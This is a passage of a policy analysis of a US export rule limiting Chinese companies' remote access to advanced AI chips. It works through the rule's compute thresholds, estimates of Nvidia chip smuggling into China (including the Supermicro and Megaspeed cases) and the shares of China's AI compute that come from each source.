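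The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show each user. BIS considers them less of a security threat than advanced AI models. ByteDance clearly benefits because TikTok depends on such a system. But a B300 that ranks videos can also train a language model, so an operator relying on the exemption would need to know what its tenant runs.

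### Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which Stan describes as monthly.

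Oracle can therefore keep bringing chips into Malaysia under this exemption, but it still needs a licence for chips that serve ByteDance above the threshold. Aolani Cloud, whose holding company is in the Cayman Islands, now needs a licence for any advanced chip it imports into Malaysia, even if it rents the chip to a local hospital. For neoclouds like Aolani, this may matter more than the remote-access control, because they would need the licence even if they dropped their Chinese customers.

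BIS also tightened a control that requires contract chipmakers to presume that certain advanced chips are for restricted data-centre use unless the designer can show otherwise. Designers in China and other countries subject to the licence requirement now have fewer ways to show this. According to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026), a factory can no longer rely on a customer's stated specifications alone. TSMC has reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers. The control extends to chips from the 16- and 14-nanometre generation, which is about a decade old, so it could disrupt supplies for phones, televisions and cars.

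BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. A Chinese company that finishes training a model abroad before it loses remote access should therefore still be able to download the model, unless another restriction applies.

### How many chips make 12 million TPP

TPP adds up across chips, so dividing the threshold by the TPP of one chip gives the number of chips:

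- H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758
- B300 at 54,000 TPP: 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 222
- B300 at 60,000 TPP: 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200

The B300 has two results because Nvidia sells it in versions with different speeds. The version in eight-chip servers performs about 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, and the version in 72-chip racks about 15,000 trillion.

The H200 result agrees with an older conversion. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given many countries a quota of 790 million TPP each, which Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* equated with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. That is 15,800 TPP per chip, almost exactly the H200's rating. Each country's quota would have been about 66 times the new threshold for a data centre.

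Press reports have put the threshold at about four racks. This is right for racks of B200s, which perform about 40,000 TPP each, but too high for B300s:

- B200: 12,000,000 ÷ (72 × 40,000) ≈ 4.2 racks
- B300: 12,000,000 ÷ (72 × 60,000) ≈ 2.8 racks

The export rules use whichever number length produces the highest TPP, which for the B300 is four bits. Rating the B300 on 8-bit arithmetic instead would also give a limit of about four racks, because it is no faster than the B200 at 8 bits. An operator that treated four B300 racks as safe could exceed the actual limit by more than 40%.

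In data-centre terms the threshold is small. It takes 95 standard servers to hold 758 H200s, and they draw just under one megawatt, compared with 473 megawatts for the computing equipment at DayOne's Nusajaya campus. The rentals with known chip counts are all many times larger:

| Chinese customer | Chips | Approximate H100e | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | 2,300 Blackwells | 5,750 | 8 |
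| Tencent | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | 49 |
| ByteDance, through Aolani | 36,000 B200s planned | 90,000 | 119 |

Tencent's Japanese provider would have to spread its chips over about 50 data centres to stay below the threshold at each one, and even INF Tech's supplier would need eight.

### One allowance for all Chinese customers

The 12 million TPP threshold most likely applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. Morrison Foerster describes it as a limit on access at a data centre, and advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. That advice makes most sense if operators have to count their Chinese customers' access together.

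The wording leaves some doubt, however. BIS's explanation of the rule and the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), both refer to computing power supplied to "an entity", in the singular, so a lawyer could argue that each customer has its own allowance.

Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H200s in one building. Each uses about 1.6 million TPP, and together they use 15.8 million. If each customer had its own allowance, the operator would need no licence and could add any number of Chinese tenants as long as none was large. That would defeat the rule's stated purpose of limiting Chinese access to large amounts of computing power, so an operator would be unwise to rely on this reading unless BIS confirms it.

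Operators cannot avoid the limit just by using several buildings, because sites count as one if a network joins them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. Two halls in Johor that train one model together would clearly count as one. It is less clear whether two sites do when a Chinese company rents them from unrelated operators and uses its own software to divide users' questions between them. The customer has linked the sites, but the operators may not know about each other.

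### Existing contracts

BIS gave companies several dates to work to:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Last day to complete qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Existing services above the threshold need a licence |

The February deadline applies to data centres that were already giving Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP. Those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Under this wording, an operator risks its future supply of chips, but the existing service is not plainly illegal.

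The reason is probably that the rule is triggered when chips move or their use changes. Neither happens when ByteDance keeps using chips it has rented since 2025. BIS may have doubted that it could forbid the service outright, so it used its control over the next shipment instead. This should work on a cloud company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less well on one content to keep renting out the chips it has until they wear out.

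### Sellers and lenders went further than the rule

On 26 November CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that sellers of Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. Stan notes that this is stricter than Nvidia's own limit. It is also stricter than the rule, which permits small rentals without a licence and larger ones with one. The sellers' caution makes sense because a seller cannot easily check how many chips a neocloud will rent to Chinese customers a year later, and may face penalties if officials decide it should have known.

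Shipments to Southeast Asia have also been disrupted. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four countries there that now need licences. Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, have reportedly told customers in those countries that they cannot deliver existing orders. Banks have reportedly paused loans for related projects.

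Some operators are trying to sell hardware that they can no longer rent out as planned. After the rule took effect, thousands of B300s went up for sale, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese firms, and Asian data centres began looking for American customers. Stan reported that B300 rental prices had fallen about 7% in a month by 26 November. That is a small fall for a market that may be losing some of its largest customers, perhaps because other buyers are taking up the capacity. Most existing Chinese tenants also still had almost three months before the deadline, so prices in March will better show the rule's effect.

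SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the price Tencent agreed with its Japanese provider, that sum would pay for access to about 157,000 B200s. Some of the delayed business may resume, though, if operators get licences or find other tenants.

China has threatened countermeasures. Refusing to buy Nvidia's chips would be a weak one, because Beijing already keeps most H200s out and Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips to China two days before the rule took effect.

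### Does BIS have the authority?

The main legal objection comes from BIS's past opinions. According to Wiley, the agency concluded in January 2009 that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014.

The new rule is easier to defend because it leaves most of that position in place. BIS has long restricted exports based on what the buyer will do with an item, such as building missiles, and it has now added another forbidden use. This reasoning is strongest for new shipments and weaker for a chip that has been in a Malaysian rack for two years, when all that happens is that the operator signs a new tenant. A foreign operator might argue that BIS is regulating a service and calling it a transfer.

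BIS describes the control as "a logical extension of existing controls", which also bears on whether past rentals were legal. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, some doubt arose about the existing licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations, and BIS then announced that it would not enforce that rule. BIS confirmed in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied.

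BIS describes the existing requirement as covering chips "for" companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. If "for" covers only chips that the Chinese company receives, an ordinary rental was legal. If it also covers chips that a neocloud bought to fill one Chinese customer's order, a deployment like Aolani's for ByteDance may have needed a licence all along. The 2009 and 2014 opinions support the narrower meaning, and an operator that relied on them would have a good defence.

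In its May guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allowed "bona fide" operators that otherwise follow the regulations to keep using and servicing the chips they hold "until further notice", even if the chips have a doubtful history. This permission concerns how the operator obtained the chips, so an operator that serves Chinese customers above the threshold is still subject to the February deadline.

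### Finding the customer

Cloud companies know who pays them, but a Chinese developer could rent through a Singapore reseller with no visible Chinese owner. The rule covers such indirect access and would still require a licence above the threshold, but BIS would have to discover the arrangement to enforce it.

BIS can put pressure on governments as well as companies. It has threatened import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower standing in the American export-control system for countries that tolerate evasion, and it could blacklist the companies involved. These threats are probably credible to Malaysia and Singapore, which want American chips and access to the American market. But carrying them out would also hurt the many operators there with no Chinese customers, so BIS may hesitate to do so over a few hidden tenants.

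The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues noted in December, after the rule took effect, that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

### What Chinese companies can do below the threshold

A cluster of 757 H200s needs no licence under the remote-access control and can still do useful work. On a cluster that size, the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3 would take:

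2,788,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,683 hours, or about five months

V3 dates from late 2024. Newer frontier models need far more computing power, so training one could take several years rather than five months. A small cluster is better suited to adapting an existing model, testing ideas or training specialised models.

The threshold restricts inference less than training. One server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. A cluster just below the limit could run 94 copies. A company that rented such clusters from 20 unconnected operators would have more than 15,000 H200s. It would not need to link the clusters for inference, because each copy of the model can run independently. A single training run would link the same chips into one system 20 times the threshold.

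According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis therefore expects that Chinese developers may move training to China and run inference abroad. Previously, they trained abroad and served Chinese users from home. The change would be awkward because Huawei's chips compare worst with Nvidia's in training and China's data rules limit what can be sent abroad. Foreign inference would mainly help companies with many users outside China, such as ByteDance. They would still need to find operators willing to take them, and the sellers' refusals have made even small Chinese tenants a risk.

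### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle part of the legal dispute by giving BIS explicit power over remote access. In mid-January 2026, the House of Representatives voted by a large majority for the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat remote access as an export (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill had not become law by early December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among pending bills.

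The act would matter most for chips that are already installed. BIS could require a licence for the rental itself, without having to show that a chip had moved or that its use had changed, and could replace the vague threat of "future export restrictions" with a direct prohibition. BIS would still have to write rules under the act and find out who the customers were. But a court would have less reason to question the agency's authority over cloud computing, which it has twice declared outside its regulations, because Congress would have granted that authority.

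## Nvidia chips brought into China without a licence

Nobody has a complete count of the Nvidia chips that have entered China in breach of American export controls. Researchers infer the total from criminal cases, what dealers in China tell journalists, and gaps in customs records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate, 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the low end is about seven times the computing power of the 40,000 licensed H200s that had reached the mainland by November 2026.

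The estimate covers only chips and servers that physically entered China, not chips rented abroad. Epoch AI averaged two separate calculations, one starting with chips that went missing outside China and the other with chips on sale inside it.

### Scaling up the known cases

For the calculation outside China, Epoch AI listed the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. Two cases make up almost 90% of the computing power on the list:

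| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia, a Singapore cloud company | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All others | about 17,000 | about 20,000 |
| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

The true total could be lower than 282,000 H100e, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It is probably higher, because other smugglers have gone undetected. To correct for both, Epoch AI first assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that possibly none of the Megaspeed chips did. It then divides by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has been detected.

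A simplified version, using midpoints for the two big cases, runs as follows:

- Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 55,000
- other cases: 30,000
- after the discount for inaccurate reports: 191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

The result then depends on the detection rate:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
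| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives 530,000 H100e for this half of the estimate, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate from 10% to 80% reproduces almost all of that range, so the other assumptions matter much less.

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI chose a middle value of 25%, partly because investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, since catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. This reasoning is reasonable, but the 25% is still a guess, and the calculation depends heavily on it.

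Using the same detection rate for every case is also questionable. A scheme worth billions of dollars leaves more traces than a dealer moving a few dozen chips, so investigators may have found most of the large schemes and few of the small ones. If so, multiplying the whole list by four would add several Supermicro-sized schemes that never existed. But investigations take time, so large cases from 2025 may still be secret.

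### Counting the sellers

Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise them and sometimes talk to reporters. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. CNAS used such reports to estimate smuggling in 2024, and Epoch AI adapted its method:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of the trade that goes through sellers

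For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and about 82% of the trade going through them. The geometric middle of each range gives:

75 × 1,565 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips

The volume per seller is the least certain input, because the top of its range is almost 60 times the bottom. One dealer told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, while another described a single order of 2,000. Shops may also advertise chips they do not have, and two brokers may describe the same shipment.

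For 2024 and 2025 together, this half of the estimate comes to 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The combined estimate of 660,000 is closer to this figure than to the 530,000 from known cases, even though Epoch AI gave the known cases more weight. This is because both calculations occasionally produce very large totals, which raise the median when the two are averaged. Averaging also narrows the range, perhaps too much, since both halves draw on several of the same cases.

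### Why CNAS and ChinaTalk got lower figures

ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e through 2025, about a third less than Epoch AI. The two estimates are closer when they count chips instead of computing power:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 0.76 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 0.94 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 1.44 |
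| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 1.71 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 1.20 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 1.42 |

The yearly figures do not add up exactly because each is the middle estimate from its own simulation. Over the two years, Epoch AI counts 23% more chips than ChinaTalk and assumes the average chip is 19% more powerful, so its estimate of total computing power is 47% higher.

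For 2024, CNAS assumed that about two-thirds of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s and the rest mostly A100s, which have less than a third of the computing power. Epoch AI put the share of H100s and H200s at 83%. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips were Blackwells, a higher share than ChinaTalk assumed. The evidence favours the higher share. The Financial Times reported in mid-2025 that the B200 was the most sought-after smuggled chip and widely available, and prosecutors in the Supermicro case describe shipments of B200s from April.

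The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's model for its count of sellers. If the press reports behind that model exaggerate the trade, all three estimates are too high.

### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling. They accuse the co-founder and others at the company of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, from which brokers moved most of them to China. The only specific figure they give for servers that reached China is $510 million, for April and May 2025. At the same computing power per dollar, that would be about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the 141,000 on Epoch AI's list.

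The front company's size supports the larger figure, since prosecutors say it had no room to store or use so many servers. According to Grunewald, a Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received the $2.5 billion of equipment, which would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Thailand as a whole has only a few hundred megawatts. The allegations have yet to be proven in court.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

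Megaspeed, founded in Singapore in 2023, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal for a company without a Chinese parent, but Alibaba had reportedly lent Megaspeed money, with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as collateral. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that traces illicit trade, found a complicated ownership structure whose owners may have ties to China. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg.

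American investigators had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said they had asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its sales records. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singapore officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation.

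Greenwood and Cameron (2026) report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Singapore had begun its own investigation in February 2025 into suspected false declarations about server purchases. Megaspeed told them that Alice Huang left the company that August. Apart from the question of where the chips went, American officials also suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

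In late 2025, at the US government's request, Nvidia checked Megaspeed's equipment. It found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them, but did not say how many were in the warehouses. Grunewald notes that Jensen Huang has since said the company "counted every one".

New chips often wait in warehouses, so Nvidia's explanation may be at least partly right. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, which combine B300s with an Nvidia processor, in November 2025. If they were still in storage, they could account for a third of the missing chips. But they arrived five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, Nvidia says that the ban is still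 in place and that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send only parts and replacements. It is unclear who supplied the GB300s.

Bloomberg also found that the count Nvidia gave officials of the chips Megaspeed bought through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. The low count might explain why Nvidia could say in mid-November 2025 that everything was where it should be, since inspectors could have found every chip on the incomplete list without accounting for the rest.

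Megaspeed denies smuggling. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it over six months and found "no evidence" of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia says investigators "debunked" the claims. The American government was still pursuing the criminal investigation in November 2026, though it announced no charges against Megaspeed. That month the company pledged to cooperate, according to Scripps News' *Company linked to Nvidia CEO affair pledges cooperation* (2026), and announced an audit of its own stock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

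With a detection rate of 25%, the simplified calculation above gives a national estimate of about 435,000 H100e if none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China and 790,000 if all of them did.

A much larger allegation, if true, would raise the estimate. Two people who know Alice Huang told The Information that Huang had helped arrange shipments to China of about 240,000 banned chips worth at least $7.5 billion. That is more than half the number Epoch AI estimates for 2024 and 2025 combined. Megaspeed may have bought some of the same chips, so this figure should not be added to Megaspeed's.

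### What customs records can show

Customs records provide a check that does not depend on catching smugglers. In September 2026 Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the two countries' figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole gap consisted of AI servers like those in the Supermicro case, it would represent:

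$3.2 billion ÷ $2.5 billion × 141,000 ≈ 180,000 H100e

Legal trade could also account for much of that gap. China records the country where goods were made, according to Nanos and colleagues, whereas an exporting country usually records where it sends them. When a server made in Malaysia reaches China through Singapore, Malaysia may therefore record an export to Singapore, while China records an import from Malaysia. Exporting countries may also leave goods in transit out of their figures.

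Some of the servers may have held H20s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence until April 2025. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth of them. If less than a fifth of those chips had reached China in Malaysian-made servers shipped through a third country, they would account for the whole gap without anyone breaking American law.

But false declarations would also produce the pattern that Juniewicz found. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers whose papers described them as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). They later stopped a $12.2 million shipment labelled as electric components, as Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported in October. Servers labelled this way would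 be missing from Malaysia's server export figures but could still appear in China's server import figures.

Records of individual shipments are stronger evidence, but they cover much less trade. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, less than 0.5% of the Malaysian gap. The group also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It counted only chips that documents named explicitly, so these are minimum figures.

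Nanos and colleagues make a bolder claim, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They do not convert this into H100e, but two power figures allow a rough conversion:

- at the H200's 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server: about 1.2 million H100e
- at the computing power per megawatt of DayOne's Nusajaya campus: about 1.9 million H100e

The higher result exceeds the top of Epoch AI's range, although that range stops at the end of 2025. The claim rests partly on private data that outsiders cannot check. The public evidence begins with another customs mismatch, in which China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. The authors acknowledge that such gaps arise when one side records goods by origin and the other by destination, and that ordinary servers share the same customs code.

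Their better evidence is the price. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, after a sharp rise in 2026. Eight B300s alone would cost $320,000 at the $40,000 apiece that Epoch AI has assumed elsewhere, so AI servers are a plausible explanation and ordinary ones are not. The authors put the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If every dollar went on eight-chip B300 servers costing $400,000 each, the trade would contain:

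$11 billion ÷ $400,000 × 8 = 220,000 chips, or about 550,000 H100e

The last step counts a B300 as 2.5 H100e, its approximate speed at 8-bit arithmetic.

The number of chips is generous, because the average price includes ordinary servers and some of the AI servers may hold licensed H200s. The figures also imply that Chinese customs officers let thousands of expensive AI servers through and recorded them, even though they have been checking imports of Nvidia chips more strictly since October 2025. They may be enforcing the limits unevenly, or something else may explain the average price.

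Growing shipments into Malaysia are weak evidence of smuggling by themselves. Taiwan sent $1.87 billion worth of computers there in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Malaysia was building large data centres at the time, which could explain the growth. But when legal trade is this large, smugglers could divert billions of dollars' worth of servers without changing the totals much.

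Chips that report their location would give a better count than any of these methods. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest in the idea among American policymakers. Location reporting would help most with future sales.

### What smuggled chips lack

A smuggled chip is usually less useful than its H100e rating suggests, because Nvidia does not repair it or supply spare parts. In a cluster of thousands of chips, parts fail regularly, and one failure can interrupt a training run on all of them. Independent workshops can do some repairs, but they lack Nvidia's supply of new parts.

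Smuggled chips are also expensive. Epoch AI found that resellers may charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one case, dealers resold about $50 million worth of hardware for $103 million.

Many buyers get only a few hundred chips at a time. That is enough to run models for users or adapt existing ones, but a developer cannot combine small lots in different cities into one large training cluster. If prosecutors are right, the Supermicro shipments were big enough for large clusters. Some leading Chinese developers reportedly use banned Nvidia chips inside China.

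### How smuggling responds to legal supply

Chip smuggling was already established when Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips before the ban ended in July. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, more than half of them B200s. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall once Washington allowed H20 sales again. It is unclear whether it recovered after Beijing discouraged companies from buying H20s.

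Legal sales can replace only some smuggled chips. A company that wants H200s may stop paying a smuggler's premium if it can buy them legally, but the US government has never allowed Blackwell sales to China. Blackwells explain much of the recent growth in smuggled computing power, which tripled between 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds.

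The American rule of 19 November 2026 will probably increase demand for smuggled Blackwells, because companies that lose access to the ones they rent abroad cannot legally import them. But it makes the chips harder to obtain in Southeast Asia. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required 30 days' notice before anyone exports advanced American AI chips (Bloomberg Government, *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling*, 2025). In November 2026 it was working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling, and bankers said they had halted about half the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026).

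The most likely short-term result is fewer smuggled chips at higher prices. Asian data centres are trying to sell thousands of B300s, which could delay this if some reach smugglers. Tighter controls in Southeast Asia would also have less effect if Nanos and colleagues are right that the largest source of smuggled chips is re-export from the United States.

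## How much of China's compute comes from each source

Chips designed in China supply about a third of the computing power that Chinese companies can use, and about half of the computing power located in China. These shares come from ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate, which counts all four sources in H100 equivalents (H100e), mostly as of the end of 2025. They overstate Chinese factories' contribution, because TSMC in Taiwan probably made the logic dies in many of Huawei's chips. The Chinese share has probably grown in 2026, partly because most of the H200 imports predicted in one prominent forecast never arrived.

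### Adding up the four sources

| Source | Computing power (H100e) | Range | Share of total | Share inside China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% | 50% |
| Licensed imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% | 25% |
| Unlicensed imports | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% | 25% |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% | – |
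| Total | 2,842,000 | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% | 100% |

The domestic share depends on whether the total includes rented chips:

- all accessible computing power: 904,000 ÷ 2,842,000 ≈ 32%
- inside China only: 904,000 ÷ 1,816,000 ≈ 50%

Rented chips are the largest source and the only one that Chinese companies do not own. AMD's chips make up only about 22,000 H100e of the licensed imports. If nearly all the rented and smuggled chips are Nvidia's, Nvidia chips provide about two-thirds of the computing power available to Chinese companies.

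Smugglers brought in as much computing power as legal trade did, with far fewer chips. Chinese customers legally bought almost 2 million foreign AI chips, compared with about 378,000 smuggled ones, but three-quarters of the legal chips were H20s, which are slow at arithmetic. Another 198,000 were A100s, bought before the October 2022 controls, when demand for AI chips was much lower. ChinaTalk is less sure of the A100 figure than of the later ones, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide rather than in a special Chinese version. ChinaTalk's total also includes chips that have since worn out, and some of the A100s are now six years old.

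### How far the share could be wrong

Changing one input at a time, and keeping the other three at their central values, shows which uncertainties matter most:

| Input | Domestic share at its low end | Domestic share at its high end |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 37% | 25% |
| Unlicensed imports | 35% | 24% |
| Licensed imports | 33% | 31% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 22% | 36% |

Remote access is the largest uncertainty in China's total compute (ChinaTalk calls it "the mother of all uncertainties"), but the estimate of Chinese chips matters slightly more for the domestic share. Company reports give a fair idea of how many chips Huawei and its rivals have sold, but converting those chips into H100e is harder, especially for Huawei. If the errors in all four inputs pushed the domestic share in the same direction, it could be as low as 13% or as high as 48%, though that is unlikely.

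Using Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e modestly lowers the domestic share, to 30% of total compute and 45% of the compute located in China.

All these figures use manufacturers' advertised speeds. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that China is short of advanced computing capacity while some of its lower- and mid-tier capacity is underused. Liang blames incompatible software, poor scheduling and a mismatch between what data centres offer and what customers need. Software problems probably affect Chinese chips more than Nvidia's. If Chinese chips did only 70% as much useful work relative to their ratings as foreign chips do, the domestic share would be 25% instead of 32%. The 70% is hypothetical, but some correction is probably needed.

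The domestic share also looks worse when measured by memory bandwidth. The 1.5 million H20s together have about one and a half times the bandwidth of all the Huawei chips in the estimate, even if every 910B had as much as the newer 910C. Licensed imports therefore matter far more for the decode stage of inference than their 16% share suggests.

### No rented chips, or many more H200s

The same stock can show how much American and Chinese policy could change the domestic share. An H200 counts as one H100e, so the chips can be added directly:

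| Scenario | Total (H100e) | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|
| Stock as estimated | 2,842,000 | 32% |
| No remote access | 1,816,000 | 50% |
| H200 imports at the full cap of 890,000 | 3,732,000 | 24% |
| 40,000 H200s delivered | 2,882,000 | 31% |
| No remote access, but H200 imports at the full cap | 2,706,000 | 33% |

Losing all remote access would cut Chinese companies' computing power by 36% but raise the domestic share from 32% to 50%. Filling the H200 cap would add almost a third to the total and lower the domestic share to 24%. A rising domestic share therefore does not necessarily mean that Chinese developers are better off. The share can rise because Huawei is making more chips, or only because developers have lost access to Nvidia's.

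The 40,000 H200s that had reached the mainland by November lower the domestic share by less than half a percentage point. This effect is far smaller than the uncertainty in any other input.

In theory, a full quota of H200s would replace 87% of the rented computing power. Chinese companies would have to spend about $24 billion on the chips, at $27,000 each, and would also need buildings and electricity to run them. Many of the rented chips are B200s, which are faster, so companies would need about two and a half H200s to replace each one.

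The complete loss of remote access is an extreme case, since the November rule still permits licensed rentals and small rentals. If half the rented capacity remained available, the domestic share would be 39%.

### Many "domestic" chips contain Taiwanese dies

Huawei's chips account for about 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e in the domestic figure. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, which have one logic die each, and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, which have two:

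- 910B: 600,000 × 1 = 600,000 dies
- 910C: 650,000 × 2 = 1.3 million dies
- total: 1.9 million dies

Huawei probably obtained about 2.9 million dies from TSMC through Sophgo. That is enough for every Ascend chip in the count, since Huawei would have needed 2.7 million even if 30% of the packages failed in assembly.

It does not follow that TSMC made them all. SMIC was producing Ascend dies in the same years, and Huawei could have kept some of the Taiwanese ones in reserve. No public figures show the mix. But the effect on the domestic share is large if "domestic" means that a Chinese factory made the logic dies:

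| Share of Huawei's computing power from TSMC dies | Chinese-made share of total | Chinese-made share inside China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 50% |
| Half | 19% | 31% |
| All | 7% | 11% |

Even the bottom row may overstate Chinese factories' output, because it assumes that they made all the chips from other Chinese designers. Those designers have sold about 1.2 million chips, which provide only about 204,000 H100e. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head leads with 70,500, followed by Cambricon with 44,000, Hygon with 27,000 and Baidu's Kunlunxin with 26,000.

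ChinaTalk's counts do not separate these chips by factory, and at least some of the designers have used foreign factories. Samsung made Baidu's first Kunlun chip in South Korea, and Biren designed its first large AI processor for TSMC's 7-nanometre process. TSMC's reported pause in shipments after the November rule suggests that some designers still relied on factories in Taiwan, although the paused orders may have been for phones or cars instead of data centres.

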